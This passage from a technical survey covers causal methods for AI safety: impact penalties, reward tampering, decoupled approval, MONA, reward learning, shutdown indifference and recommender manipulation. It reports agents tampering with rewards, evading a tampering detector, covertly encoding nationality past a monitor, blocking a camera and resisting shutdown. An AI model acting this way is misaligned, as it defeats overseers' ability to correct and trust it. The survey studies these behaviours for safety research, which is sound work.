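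$$U(s,a) - \lambda_t \sum_i |q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)|.$$

After each action the system observes a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 and 1, and adjusts the weight:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the loss rate that the operator will tolerate and $\eta$ is a step size. Losses make the system more cautious, and safe steps make it less cautious. Armstrong and Levinstein worried about having to guess the weight in advance. This method avoids that, but the system learns partly by making mistakes.

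The guarantee follows from the update rule. Assume that the baseline action never causes a loss, that every other proposed action has a positive penalty, and that there are finitely many states and actions. Then some weight $\bar\lambda$ is high enough that the system always picks the baseline. From that point losses stop, so $\lambda_t$ can never exceed $\bar\lambda + \eta$ if it starts below that level. Adding up the updates shows that the average loss after $t+1$ steps is at most

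$$\alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{t+1}.$$

This holds even if an adversary chooses the sequence of states. If $\bar\lambda$ is 3, $\lambda_0$ is 0 and $\eta$ is 0.3, the average loss after 300 steps is at most 3.7 percentage points above the target.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software bugs from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. For each bug, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches with different amounts of effort, and the patch with the least effort was the baseline. Half the time, at random, Sonnet had secret instructions to hide a security flaw in the most thorough patch. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each patch after seeing it with four random files from the project.

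| Rule for choosing a patch | Chosen patches with a planted flaw | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0% | 12.0% |
| Calibrated, target 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Calibrated, target 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Calibrated, target 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the most thorough | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method stayed close to its targets, but at the 5 per cent target it fixed only seven more bugs than always choosing the baseline. It did better in a text-adventure game with ethical choices. With a 15 per cent target, violations fell from 21.5 to 12.7 per cent and the agent's reward stayed about the same. In a second game, a 10 per cent target cut violations from 30.0 to 8.2 per cent, but the reward fell by about a quarter.

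They also compared the method with the original fixed weight in a gridworld where the number of animals the agent might harm changes with the seasons. At nearly equal rates of harm (22.9 and 22.5 per cent), the calibrated agent earned a total reward of 70 and the fixed-weight agent 62. The fixed weight was too strict in winter, when there were few animals to harm.

This method doesn't depend on the unobserved outcomes of actions that the system didn't take. The overseers score the proposed actions before the system acts, and the loss depends only on the action it then takes. Even in the text games, where the loss counts violations beyond those of the available option with the fewest, it is calculated by comparing labels that a language model assigns to every option in advance.

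This method requires that someone can observe the loss. In the software experiment, the researchers knew which patches were flawed because they had arranged the flaws. In the busy room, an operator could not use "the agent broke a vase that would have survived" as the loss, because nobody can observe whether the vase would have survived. The operator could use "the vase broke", but then doing nothing produces a loss half the time, so the baseline is no longer safe and no weight can bring the loss rate below one half. Overman and Bayati add that a method that controls a long-run rate is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes.

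### What the measurable penalties miss

Some gaps in impact measures are unrelated to chance. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, a chemical plant's controller is penalized for the mass of its waste, so it may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a larger amount of harmless waste. Attainable utility preservation and the future-task method protect only the agent's own options, as *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) observes, so an action that limits other people can incur little penalty. Naiff and Goel discuss a related loophole: an agent penalized for increasing its own abilities can avoid the penalty by building a second machine that has those abilities, provided it doesn't control the machine. Armstrong and Levinstein's measure is less exposed to this loophole because it compares states of the world.

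A penalty that compares averages can also miss a change in risk. Suppose exactly one of two vases survives if the agent does nothing, while its action saves both or breaks both with equal probability. An auxiliary goal that counts intact vases has the same expected value whether or not the agent acts, so the penalty is zero. The designer can fix this by adding a goal that is met only if both vases survive, or by comparing whole distributions instead of averages. Both fixes require only ordinary experiments.

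No such repair is available when the agent changes which vases break but leaves every probability the same. Suppose the agent keeps the clumsy visitor out of the room but knocks the vase over itself 10 per cent of the time. The vase still survives 90 per cent of the time, so an interventional penalty on its condition is zero. But if the agent's accidents are independent of the visitor's, in 9 per cent of cases the agent breaks a vase that would have survived the visitor. If the vases were patients, those cases would count as harm as Richens and colleagues define it.

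Armstrong and Levinstein would accept some omissions of this kind. In their example, an AI makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter on the day of a very close election. The voter has apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. They argue that this should count as low impact because all sorts of minor events could have swung such an election, so they consider only changes that someone could have predicted beforehand. Krakovna and colleagues, writing later, instead consider whether this particular vase would have survived.

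The breakfast and the broken vase both change an actual outcome without changing its probability, so no interventional measure of those outcomes can penalise one but not the other. A cross-world penalty would apply to both, and in a chaotic environment it would apply to almost everything, because even small movements eventually alter the weather. Lindner and colleagues warn that an agent that compares itself with one particular alternative history may then do nothing, unless the designer makes the penalty too weak to prevent real damage.

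## Reward learning and shutdown: removing the agent's influence on its own goal

Impact measures penalise changes to the world in general. Other proposals protect only the things that set the agent's goal: its reward function, the people who rate it, or its off switch. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the danger of an agent tampering with its reward function, using a grid in which the agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the reward program initially rewards rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the program. The agent can also change the program directly by stepping on either of two tiles. An ordinary reinforcement learner gets the most reward by making the program reward both rocks and diamonds, and then collecting both.

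### Scoring the future with the present reward function

Under *current-reward optimisation*, the agent predicts what would follow from each plan and scores these futures with its current reward function. Rewriting the function therefore does not in itself raise a plan's score. But if the agent expects to pursue whatever reward function it has later, it has a reason to protect the current one. In the grid, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. Everitt and colleagues also describe an agent that plans as though it will always pursue its current reward function. This agent has no reason to avoid the user or step on the tiles, so the user corrects it and it gathers diamonds.

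Both agents need only interventional information, namely the states that would follow each plan, which they score with an already written function. The agent that ignores future corrections is wrong about its own later behaviour, but it still forecasts the outcome of each plan separately. The safety argument assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If people could read the function, the agent might gain by changing it to appear cooperative.

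Designers can apply the same idea by rewarding a recommender for clicks predicted by a separately trained *frozen preference model* instead of actual clicks. They can train this model on associational or interventional data, but like a fixed delicate state, it does not reflect changes in taste that the system did not cause.

### Rating an action that the agent did not take

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes continuing to collect feedback but separating it from the agent's behaviour. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, $a$, and asks a supervisor to rate the other, $k$. Training then makes $k$ more or less likely according to the rating.

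Let $\delta(s,k)$ be the supervisor's true rating of $k$ in state $s$. Action $a$ leads to a new state $s'$, where tampering may have added an error $c_{s'}$ to the rating that the agent receives. The average update to the policy $\pi$ is

$$E[(\delta(s,k)+c_{s'})\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)] = E[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)] + E[c_{s'}]\,E[\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)].$$

The term $\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)$ is the change in the policy's parameters that most increases the probability of $k$. It averages to zero over all the actions, because their probabilities must add up to 1. On average, the tampering error therefore cancels out, and the agent learns as though the ratings were accurate.

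For example, suppose an agent can either work, which the supervisor rates 1, or tamper, which the supervisor rates 0 but which adds 10 to the next rating. If the supervisor rates the action the agent takes, working gets 1 and tampering gets 10. Under decoupled approval, if the agent does each half the time, its ratings are 5 too high on average, whichever action it asks about. Working then averages 6 and tampering 5, so training favours working.

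This method needs the average approval of each action, which is an interventional quantity. The independent draw serves the same purpose as the random erasures in a counterfactual oracle.

The proof requires tampering to add the same amount to every rating, an assumption that Uesato and colleagues consider too strong for many real settings. An action may improve only its own ratings, as when an agent persuades its supervisor that persuasion is good. In the example, if tampering added 10 only to ratings of tampering, tampering would score higher than working once the agent tampered more than a tenth of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the method still works if actions that improve only their own ratings are rare enough.

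They tested it in a three-dimensional game in which the agent collects apples. The game stored each rating or reward as the distance between two blocks, so the agent could tamper with it by pushing them. The ratings came from a network trained on the true rewards and did not penalise tampering.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
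| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Ratings of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards that the agent cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent trained against the detector learned to move each block a little at a time, which the detector often missed. The agent trained on secure rewards had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6 per cent was probably accidental. Most of the improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning came before decoupling, when the agent began to maximise a rating of its current action instead of its total future reward.

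### Rewarding one step at a time

MONA, the training method from Farquhar and colleagues, relies only on that change. It needs two quantities, an action's immediate reward and an overseer's rating of how useful the action looks for the future, and both are interventional.

In one experiment, a language model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality without mentioning it. It described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and its decisions followed the tone. When the researchers changed only the nationality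 in the applications, the ordinarily trained model's score fell sharply. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and the same change did not affect it.

The method failed when Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's judgement with a trial run. A fixed model read the rewritten application and made the decision, and the result became the rating. The model in training learned to steer the fixed model through the tone of the summary. A trial run is a valid interventional measurement of an action's effects, but using it as the rating rewarded the model in training for effects of its rewriting that the designers wanted it to ignore.

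Another experiment used a grid in which the agent is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then score by pushing in both. Agents trained to look further ahead learned to block the camera, while an agent trained one step at a time, with ratings based on a well-behaved policy, never did. With noise added to the ratings, the agent had to look several steps ahead to do the task at all, but even with a lot of noise, it performed well without blocking the camera at some planning horizons.

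### Riggable, unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

An agent may have to learn its reward function from people while already acting on it. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) imagine a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as a goal. The child gets a reward of 10 for becoming a banker if banking is the goal, and 1 for becoming a doctor if medicine is.

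| How the parents would answer | Result of asking the mother | Result of asking the father | The learning process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |
| A separate coin for each parent | Banker half the time | Banker half the time | Unriggable but influenceable |
| One coin for both parents | Banker half the time | Banker half the time | Uninfluenceable |

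A learning process is *unriggable* if the expected reward function is the same under every policy, from every point in the agent's history. If the process is *riggable*, the child can choose a goal by choosing which parent to ask. Suppose asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 whichever career is the goal. In the first family, the child still asks her, because that yields a reward of 9 and asking the father yields 1, even though asking the father would yield more under either fixed goal.

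A process is *uninfluenceable* if the environment alone fixes the probabilities of the reward functions, so that the agent's questions only reveal facts that were already settled. Formally, there must be probabilities $P(R \mid \mu)$ of each reward function $R$ in each possible environment $\mu$ such that, after every complete history $h$,

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h).$$

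No such probabilities exist when each parent has a separate coin. In the environment where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", asking the mother makes banking the goal for certain, and asking the father does the same for medicine, so $P(R\mid\mu)$ would have to take two values.

Unriggability is an interventional property because it depends on comparing averages across policies. Uninfluenceability also depends on how the answers to different questions vary together. The one-coin and two-coin families give the same results in every experiment that asks only one parent.

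A reversal like the one in model B can pass the weaker test. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess program that tosses a coin to decide which side it will play and normally earns a reward of 1 if that side wins. Before the toss, the program can arrange to earn the reward if the other side wins instead. Each reward function has a probability of one half whether or not it does this, so the process is unriggable. The program still makes the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

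They prove that for every unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward function after every history. Since the agent's best policy depends only on those expectations, both processes lead to the same behaviour. The chess program's swap would therefore also be the best policy under some uninfluenceable process, though one with different reward functions from those the designer wrote, so the theorem does not rule out the swap.

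### What a person would have said

Any learning process becomes uninfluenceable if the agent's goal is whatever it would have learned under a fixed default policy. For instance, designers could tell an agent to maximise the reward function that somebody would have written in an envelope an hour from now if the agent had never been switched on. The agent can still put its own message in the envelope, but this doesn't change what the person would have written.

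Armstrong and colleagues tested such a *counterfactual reward function* in a grid version of the career example. Each move reduces the reward by 0.1, the father stands nearer than the mother, and the default policy is to ask the mother, so her answer defines the correct goal. When a separate coin flip decides each parent's answer, an ordinary agent asks the father and expects 5.2, but earns only 2.45 under the correct goal. The counterfactual agent asks the mother and earns 5.0. If both parents are certain to say "doctor", the ordinary agent avoids asking and takes the money. It expects 4.9 because it still counts banking as half its goal, but earns −0.1 under the correct goal. The counterfactual agent goes straight to the stethoscope and earns 0.9.

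With separate coins, the counterfactual agent succeeds by following the default policy, which lets it observe the counterfactual answer directly. An agent that departs from the default has to infer that answer. Everitt and colleagues draw this as a twin network, in which the reward depends on the actual state of the world and the default world's reward function. They write that the agent can learn to estimate the missing reward function if the mechanisms that produce it are learnable, stable and the same in both worlds.

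Stability alone is not enough, as an example with one user shows. Suppose an assistant earns 1 for booking the holiday that the user would have named if asked without seeing photographs. The assistant can ask directly or show photographs first, which makes the rest of the planning easier and earns an extra 0.2. Half of users say "sea" and half say "mountains", whether or not they see photographs first. These shares fit both a model in which the photographs change nobody's answer and one in which they reverse everybody's.

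| | Photographs change no answers | Photographs reverse every answer |
|---|---|---|
| Share who say "sea" to the plain question | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Share who say "sea" after photographs | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Reward: ask plainly, book the answer | 1 | 1 |
| Reward: show photographs, book the answer | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Reward: show photographs, book the opposite | 0.2 | 1.2 |

Both models are stable and fit every experiment that asks each user once. Asking the same user both ways would not settle which model is correct, because the first answer may affect the second. Yet if the assistant shows photographs and the user says "sea", booking the sea is right in one model and wrong in the other. Taking the user's answer as the goal is unriggable in both models, but it is uninfluenceable only if the photographs have no effect.

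An assistant that gives the two models equal odds expects 0.7 from showing photographs and 1 from asking plainly, so it asks plainly. If the photographs were worth more than 0.5, it would show them and guess. The designer can prevent this by making the assistant ask the plain question before anything else. The goal is then a recorded answer, like a frozen preference model. The envelope has no such record, because its default is a world in which the agent never ran.

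Everitt and colleagues also discuss agents that treat the user's true goal as a fixed unknown and everything the user says as evidence about it. This removes the counterfactual, but the designer has to specify how likely a user with each goal is to say each thing. The designer can't estimate these probabilities from data, because nobody observes the true goal.

### Compensation for being shut down

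In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. The AI then has a reason to take control of the detonator or the person, so Armstrong proposes making it indifferent to whether it is destroyed. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) develops this idea as one way to build a *corrigible* system, which cooperates when its creators try to correct it or shut it down.

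Let $H$ be 1 if the operators let the agent continue and 0 if they press the off switch. Let $R^N$ be the agent's normal utility, and $R^S$ a utility that rewards shutting down. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, give the compensating term as

$$f = E[R^N \mid H=1] - E[R^S \mid H=0].$$

The agent receives $R^N$ if the operators let it continue and $R^S + f$ if they press the switch. Its expected utility is then

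$$P(H{=}1)\,E[R^N \mid H{=}1] + P(H{=}0)\,\big(E[R^S \mid H{=}0] + f\big) = E[R^N \mid H{=}1].$$

The agent's objective no longer depends on the probability that the operators press the switch, so the agent gains nothing by changing that probability alone. It plans as though nobody will ever press the switch. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) calls this effective disbelief.

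Designers can measure both parts of $f$ by running a policy many times and averaging separately over the runs that the operators stopped and the runs they didn't. They don't need to know what the agent would have earned in a stopped run if it had continued.

A designer might still prefer to pay the agent exactly what it would have earned in that particular run. This amount, $R^N_{H=1}$, is a case-by-case counterfactual that nobody observes. But if the operators let the agent continue, $R^N_{H=1}$ is simply $R^N$, so the average over all runs is

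$$E[H R^N + (1-H)\,R^N_{H=1}] = E[R^N_{H=1}] = E[R^N \mid do(H=1)].$$

The operators can measure this average by running a trial in which they never press the switch. Therefore, ranking policies requires only an interventional expectation, even if the payment in each run is a counterfactual.

The two kinds of compensation can lead to different behaviour. Suppose good and bad days are equally common, a robot would earn 10 on good days and 2 on bad ones, and the operators press the switch only on bad days. The formula with $f$ values the robot's policy at 10, and the interventional formula values it at 6. Under the formula with $f$, the robot could gain by getting the operators to stop it whenever things go badly, like the agent that enters a lottery and arranges for somebody to press a button if it loses. The interventional formula removes that gain, but to measure its value directly, the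 operators must leave the robot running on days when they want to stop it.

The timing of the calculation also matters. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* considers a version that gives the agent whatever reward it would expect once it has reached the switch, and finds that the agent may still gain by taking a route that avoids the switch.

An indifferent agent also has no reason to prepare for shutdown. It may let the shutdown equipment decay, or build other agents that keep running after it stops. *Causal indifference*, which Carey and Everitt credit to Taylor, instead maximises

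$$E[R^N \mid do(H=1)] + E[R^S \mid do(H=0)].$$

Both terms are interventional, and the agent now prepares for both instructions without trying to influence which one it gets. Taylor describes a drawback in *two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*. The agent plans for a switch set by something other than the operators' wishes, so it has strange beliefs about how the switch relates to what people intend and will do next.

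### Defining human control

Carey and Everitt also define what such methods should achieve. In their notation, $S=0$ means that the system and any agents it has created have shut down, and $U$ is the human's utility, with 0 as neutral. The human sees information $pa^H$ before giving an instruction. $C(\varepsilon)$ is 0 if the human is vigilant under noise setting $\varepsilon$, and $C_g(\varepsilon)$ is the value $C(\varepsilon)$ takes after a change $g$ in the human's values and behaviour.

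| Property | Condition | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Obedience | $P(S=0 \mid do(H=0)) = 1$ | Interventional |
| Obedience to the instructions that people actually give | $P(H=0, S\neq 0) = 0$ | Associational |
| Vigilance | $H=0$ whenever $E[U \mid pa^H] < E[U_{S=0} \mid pa^H]$ | Interventional |
| Caution | $E[U_{S=0}] \geq 0$ | Interventional |
| A change $g$ preserves vigilance | $C(\varepsilon)=0$ implies $C_g(\varepsilon)=0$, for every $\varepsilon$ | Counterfactual |

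A system has *shutdown instructability* if it is obedient and cautious and ensures that the human is vigilant. Carey and Everitt prove that such a system leaves the human no worse off, on average, than the neutral level. Caution rules out a system that makes itself so indispensable that switching it off would do too much harm.

The counterfactual condition concerns whether people would keep control if they changed their minds. A system is *non-obstructive* if running it would be at least as good for the human as shutting it down, even after such a change. There is a proof that a system is non-obstructive for every change that preserves vigilance if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance.

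The counterfactual condition is easier to check if vigilance is already certain, because a change then preserves vigilance exactly when vigilance is still certain afterwards, and checking that requires only a probability in a single world. If people are vigilant in only 90 per cent of cases both before and after a change, no experiment of this kind can show whether the lapses occur in the same cases.

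A system can shut down at the right times without leaving anyone in control. In Carey and Everitt's example, a chatbot works out what the user really wants and shuts down whenever it should, but it also manipulates the user's instructions and then does the opposite of what the user asks. If the user came to care only about being obeyed, the chatbot would still do the opposite of every request, and the user's expected utility would be −1.

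Most of these conditions do not involve cross-world quantities, but vigilance and caution both refer to the human's true utility $U$. A designer who could specify $U$ would have much less need for an off switch, since the agent could maximise $U$ directly. Carey and Everitt therefore expect designers to rely on approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan in front of the human, or penalising side effects to encourage caution.

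## Does cutting a causal path make an agent safe when the estimate is wrong?

An agent with a path-specific objective needs some value for the delicate state, but no experiment can determine the right one beyond one time step. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a wrong value need not make the agent unsafe, as one would expect if safety depended on comparing the actual world with the one that would have followed a default action. They propose three stand-ins for the right value: a simulated default policy, a rule for how the state tends to change, or a record of its present value. They concede that these will sometimes be inaccurate, but point out that each removes the agent's incentive to control the delicate state.

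### Why a wrong number creates no incentive

For a recommender whose delicate state is the user's preferences, the argument has four steps.

1. The designer picks a stand-in $\bar z$ for the preferences, using a rule that takes neither the agent's action nor anything downstream of it as an input.
2. The training program scores every action as though the user's preferences were $\bar z$.
3. Changing the user's real preferences therefore leaves the score as it was, and the diagram of the training objective has no path from the action through preferences to the reward.
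4. The graphical criterion then rules out a control incentive under any functions and probabilities that fit the diagram, including those for which $\bar z$ is badly wrong.

Suppose a user clicks on 60 per cent of football posts and 50 per cent of cooking posts, but the designer's estimate for cooking is 70 per cent. The agent shows cooking and gets ten fewer clicks per hundred posts than it would by showing football. It still gains nothing by making the user fonder of cooking, because its score uses 70 per cent even if the user's tastes change.

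The argument's great strength is that anyone can check step 3 by reading the program the designer wrote, without running an experiment or estimating a counterfactual. But the argument also depends on a correct causal graph, a complete list of delicate variables, and an agent that optimises the modified score.

An error in the graph can leave a path open. Suppose the designer uses $\bar z$ to calculate clicks but also rewards return visits counted on the real platform. If users return more often when their preferences have changed, a path runs from the posts through the real preferences to the visits and the reward. The agent then again has an incentive to change preferences, however accurate $\bar z$ is. To close the path, the designer must know it exists. Farquhar and colleagues list this among the obstacles to using their method, since in real settings it is often unclear even how to divide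 the world into variables.

The list of delicate variables matters because the agent keeps any incentive to control variables that are not on it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that even under MONA, which cuts every path through later states, the agent keeps an incentive to control the state its action immediately produces, along with the reward and the overseer's rating for that step.

The third assumption concerns what the diagram describes. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) explains that an influence diagram can represent the causal structure that a learning algorithm optimises, which may differ from the true one. We can therefore use the absence of a path to draw conclusions about a policy that is optimal for the modified score, but not about a system that has kept habits from earlier training on real clicks.

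### Influence through a variable the designer left alone

Armstrong and Gorman, in *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021), argue that an agent can keep manipulating a variable after the designer removes its incentive to do so. Their example is a mobile game that earns money by selling weapons. Its matching system pits a new player against a stronger one who carries an expensive weapon. The new player loses, concludes that the weapon made the difference, and buys it.

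To stop this, the designer scores each match by the purchases that would follow if the player still ranked the weapons as they did before the match. In the first version of the example, the system chooses between an opponent with a longsword and one with an equally good but flashier and more expensive sword. Either match teaches the player that swords are useful. The system predicts that, under the original ranking, the player would buy the cheaper sword in both cases, so choosing the flashy opponent does not raise the score.

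In the second version, the expensive weapon is a mace. A player who loses to a mace ranks maces higher and also learns how to use one. The designer wants the system to ignore the change in ranking and count the change in skill, but no player in the data has one change without the other.

| Opponent's weapon | Skill learned | Player's ranking | Purchase if ranking decides | Purchase if skill decides |
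|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Sword | Original | Longsword | Longsword |
| Mace | Mace | Mace on top | Mace | Mace |
| Mace, ranking held fixed | Mace | Original | Longsword | Mace |

The system observes only the first two rows, and both explanations fit them. If it learns that ranking decides, the modified objective works. If it learns that skill decides, it predicts a mace sale in the third row and sends new players to lose against maces, as before. If ranking is the true cause, each sale will still seem to confirm the skill explanation.

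The stand-in here is exactly right, since the designer knows the original ranking, but the prediction of how people with that ranking would behave is wrong. Their behaviour is an interventional quantity, unlike the missing probability in a path-specific effect with a recanting witness, so a studio could try to measure it by teaching players to use a mace without first defeating them with one. Armstrong and Gorman doubt that this is easy, because skill and ranking both partly reflect what the player thinks of maces. Skill and ranking therefore have *mutual information*, meaning that knowing one helps to predict the other, and Armstrong and Gorman expect this to undermine such objectives in general.

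More data may include a few players who learn to use the mace without rating it any higher, but these may be unusual people, such as an artist who buys it for its looks. The system would then choose opponents for everyone based on what the artist does. Armstrong and Gorman prefer counterfactuals about a future random event, which has no statistical link to anything the agent can do now.

In the discussion below the post, a researcher who had helped develop the control incentive agreed that an agent without one may still change the variable as a side effect, especially if the variable and the utility are statistically dependent. The researchers had added the word "instrumental" to the concept's name to stress the difference between having this incentive and merely influencing the variable. Armstrong replied that the danger was greater than side effects, because the agent can learn to behave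 as though it were manipulating the variable on purpose.

He is right about the behaviour, but the example does not refute the four steps. The mace-matching system has no incentive to change the ranking, and would do the same if rankings never moved. The example shows instead that a system can manipulate without having an incentive to do so. The player's skill is the kind of proxy that Carey and colleagues had warned about.

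In the same discussion, Holtman gives a case where the method works. A recommender suggests five posts in turn, and the user leaves at the first one they decline. Users accept a cat post half the time. They accept a first panda post only 40 per cent of the time, but accepting it changes their opinion, and they then accept every later one. Five panda posts get 2 clicks on average and five cat posts get 0.97, so an ordinary agent shows pandas. An agent that assumes the posts don't change users' opinions values the five panda posts at only 0.66 clicks, so it shows cats.

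Holtman objects to Armstrong and Gorman's diagram because it leaves out other routes from the match to the purchase. For example, an opponent who steals the player's possessions also creates sales. The designer could add skill to the protected variables, then theft, and so on, but each addition makes the system worse at its job. Holtman says that if the designer added enough variables, it would be simpler to pick opponents at random.

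### Stability

Even with a correct graph and accurate predictions, an agent can cause damage it has no incentive to cause. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also require the delicate state to be *stable*, meaning that side effects on it are unlikely to be bad. They compare such a state to a puzzle box that comes apart when somebody presses the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. Similarly, a program that makes people type a command before it deletes their files protects against accidents but not against an intruder. Path-specific objectives suit states that resist accidents and are vulnerable only to deliberate interference.

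Farquhar and colleagues think a reward program could plausibly be stable if designers can isolate it, and so could political preferences that already withstand pressure from many sides. But they say stability could fail if the content that most interests a user, given their present outlook, is also the content that radicalises them. A recommender that only maximises today's clicks would then radicalise its users, even though changing their views doesn't add to those clicks.

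Control incentives and intention both require a path from the variable to utility, so neither covers an agent's influence on a variable that has no such path. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) addresses this with a deliberately broader definition of an incentive to influence, which includes what the analysis of control incentives treats as accidental side effects.

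Instability also means that errors in the stand-in can move a user's taste towards the designer's mistake, even though the agent has no incentive to move it. If people come to like what they see, the user with the wrong figure for cooking will see cooking posts and grow fonder of them.

### The recommender experiment

Farquhar and colleagues tested their method in a simulation that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike built in 2020, with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. A population of small neural networks recommends articles and learns from the clicks. Users who click become more loyal and so appear more often, and all users become slightly more interested in the topics they are shown. Every 10 steps, the training program replaces the worst-scoring networks with copies of the best. Under ordinary scoring, the networks gradually favour predictable users and make their tastes even more predictable.

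The researchers treated preferences as delicate and loyalty as robust, and changed the score that decides which networks survive. They tried all three stand-ins: the starting preferences, the random default policy, and the rule that strengthens each user's favourite topic. The runs lasted 2,000 steps and used 100 random seeds.

Compared with ordinary scoring, all three versions slowed preference drift by similar amounts, and the simulated random policy did slightly better than the other two. Accuracy barely fell, and loyalty changed as much as before, as intended. The extra calculation added less than 15 per cent to the training time.

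This result supports the claim that the exact number matters little, because the three stand-ins describe different futures and still produced similar behaviour. It is weaker evidence about the argument's assumptions, because the researchers knew the simulation's causal graph and which of its variables were delicate, and the operators of a real platform would not.

Preferences continued to drift under every method. They drifted somewhat even under random recommendations, because users always grew more interested in what they saw. They drifted faster when a user saw the same topic repeatedly, as happens when a recommender predicts well, so accurate prediction alone caused drift. A rival method by Krueger and colleagues moves each network to different users at every step. It reduced drift at first, but it also eventually made the networks more accurate, and preferences then drifted further.

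### Which failures an experiment can detect

A path-specific agent can go wrong because the designer drew the wrong graph, chose a poor stand-in, or applied the method to an unstable state. Experiments help much more with some of these errors than with others.

Experiments can expose some errors in the graph. Carey gives two diagrams in which a variable $W$ copies the decision $D$. Utility is $W + D$ in the first and $2D$ in the second. The two produce identical data under every policy, but only the first has a control incentive on $W$. An experimenter who sets $W$ to 0 while $D$ is 1 will see a utility of 1 in the first and 2 in the second. A trial that varies only $D$ cannot distinguish them, and nobody can directly set $W$ if it stands for a person's preferences. A trial that finds no effect also doesn't justify deleting an arrow, as models A and B showed. Experiments cannot settle which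 variables should count as delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision.

A trial of the default policy can check the stand-in's distribution of preferences across users, but not what a particular user would have preferred. It follows from the four steps that an error in these individual preferences, which no experiment can identify, reduces clicks without creating an incentive.

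Unstable dynamics are the easiest of the three to detect. A platform can randomly assign some users to the trained recommender and others to the default policy, then compare the two groups' preferences, much as the trial on X compared two feeds. This comparison includes side effects as well as manipulation, and doesn't need a causal graph or a stand-in. However, it measures only averages, and covers only the recommender's behaviour during the trial. One bad result can prove that a state is unstable, but Farquhar and colleagues regard proving stability as an open problem.

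On this evidence, the people who trust experiments have the stronger argument about manipulation as a motive, because a designer can remove the motive without knowing the counterfactual and then run a trial to look for remaining harm.

If the trial does find harmful drift and the designer wants the agent to prevent it, Carey recommends an impact measure. An example is a recommender that should resist political content creators who are drawing users towards extremism. Carey points out that penalising departures from a baseline gives the agent a control incentive on preferences, because it gains by keeping them near the baseline. The accuracy of the estimate then matters for safety. With a mistaken baseline in which the user would have clicked on 70 per cent of cooking posts, the agent gains by teaching the user to like cooking.

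## Can a simulator or a fixed random seed supply the missing quantity?

No trial can show what a particular user would have preferred under a default policy. A programmer can find this out for a simulated user by storing the random numbers that determine every chance event, rerunning the simulation with a different action, and comparing the two runs.

A programmer can simulate the busy room, where a visitor may knock over a vase, once with the agent at work and once with it idle, using the same random numbers for the visitor both times. If the vase breaks only in the first run, the agent broke a vase that would have survived. Repeating this with many stored sets of random numbers gives the joint distribution of the two outcomes, which no trial in a real room could measure. The method also handles a recanting witness, because the program can calculate a user's visit length under both sets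 of posts and pass each value to the mechanism that needs it. A programmer who can replay the random numbers doesn't need the counterfactual independence that Farquhar and colleagues would assume in a simulator.

Reusing a random seed may not be enough. A seed fixes the sequence of random numbers, but the program assigns them to events in the order the events occur. If the agent's new action triggers one extra random event, every later event gets a different number, and the visitor may hit the vase for that reason alone. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) face the same problem in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* when they change a word partway through a text and regenerate the rest, so they store the random number generator's state separately for each position in the text. Someone always has to decide which events in the two runs count as the same event.

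### Two samplers with the same probabilities

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next *token* (a word or part of a word). A separate piece of code, the sampler, then uses random numbers to pick one. Suppose a model gives "yes" and "no" a probability of 1/2 each on two prompts, and the sampler draws a number $U$ between 0 and 1.

| $U$ | Sampler 1, first prompt | Sampler 1, second prompt | Sampler 2, first prompt | Sampler 2, second prompt |
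|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 1/2 or above | no | no | no | yes |

The two samplers are models A and B written as code. Both answer "yes" half the time to each prompt, so no one can tell them apart from records of conversations. But if a programmer replays a conversation with the other prompt and the same $U$, the answer never changes with sampler 1 and always changes with sampler 2.

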